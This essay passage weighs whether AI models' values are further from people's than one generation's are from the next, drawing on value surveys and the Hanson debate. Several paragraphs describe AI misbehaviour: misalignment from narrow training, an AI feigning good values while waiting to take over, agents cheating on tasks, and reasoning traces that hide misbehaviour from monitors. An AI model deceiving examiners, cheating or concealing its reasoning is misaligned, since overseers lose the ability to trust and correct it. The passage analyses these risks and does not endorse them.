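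The experiments with narrow training suggest that an AI's training strongly affects whether it misbehaves. The model that learned to give risky financial advice gave no misaligned answers before that training and many afterwards. If misbehaviour came from something all AIs share, such as a lack of biology, training should make less difference.

On this evidence, poor training explains the misbehaviour better than alien values do, and AI systems may have learned the bad habits and the excuses from human writing. That is partly good news, since developers can improve training. But it does little to answer the safety researchers, because an AI that got its unintended goals from poor training is still misaligned, and having ordinary human ambitions would not make it less dangerous.

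### Comparing the two distances

Zhang and colleagues provide the best direct comparison because they score people and models on the same ten values. They did not calculate the distance between generations, but the Dutch study found few differences on similar values between people born decades apart. The distance between grandparents and grandchildren is therefore probably well below the 0.48 that separates the two most different countries. Leading commercial models are about 0.98 from the human average. On these abstract values, today's models appear to be much further from people than one generation is from the next.

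This favours Hanson's critics, at least for the near future. For human values to end up as far from today's as the models' values are, they would have to move further than separate histories have moved any two countries in the survey apart. Hanson could answer that values might move that far if they changed fifty times as fast as usual. He could add that the models moved towards an ideal that people endorse, and that our descendants may not.

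The result might be reversed for particular moral opinions. In 1981 only 18 percent of the British thought divorce justifiable, and now 64 percent do. If chatbots are closest to present-day Americans, as one survey comparison found, a young Briton may well agree more with a chatbot about marriage than with her great-grandfather. So which distance is greater depends on whether we measure ideals or opinions. Neither measure includes the readiness to kill or dispossess people, which is what most people fear from AI.

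### Answers and power

The models answering these questions also have little power, so their answers may not show how they would behave if they had a lot of it. Many tyrants would have said at 17 that they valued kindness, and some would have been sincere. History provides hundreds of examples of what people have done with great power, many of them bad, but nobody has a record of what an AI does when no one can stop it.

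Survey questions are also about ordinary situations, but the value correlation that matters for a powerful successor is across all the outcomes it could bring about, including extreme ones that no questionnaire covers.

A more capable system would also know what its examiners hoped to hear. An AI that cared about people would say so, but so would an AI waiting for a chance to take over, so their answers would not help us tell them apart. The grandmother has the same difficulty with a charming grandson who wants her money, but she has known him since he was born and can judge him by more than what he says.

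Zhang and colleagues found that successive model versions from the same developer had different values, so a reassuring result applies only to the version tested. The harm can also grow even if behaviour doesn't get worse. An agent that cheated in 1 percent of tasks would cheat 10,000 times in a million. Most of those cases would be trivial in school essays, but they might not be if the agents ran power stations. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute warns that more capable models could find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.

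Watching how a model reasons would be better than asking what it values. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and researchers can read it for signs of bad intentions. But this method may be becoming less effective. Fortune reports that OpenAI, when testing its Astra model, found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour.
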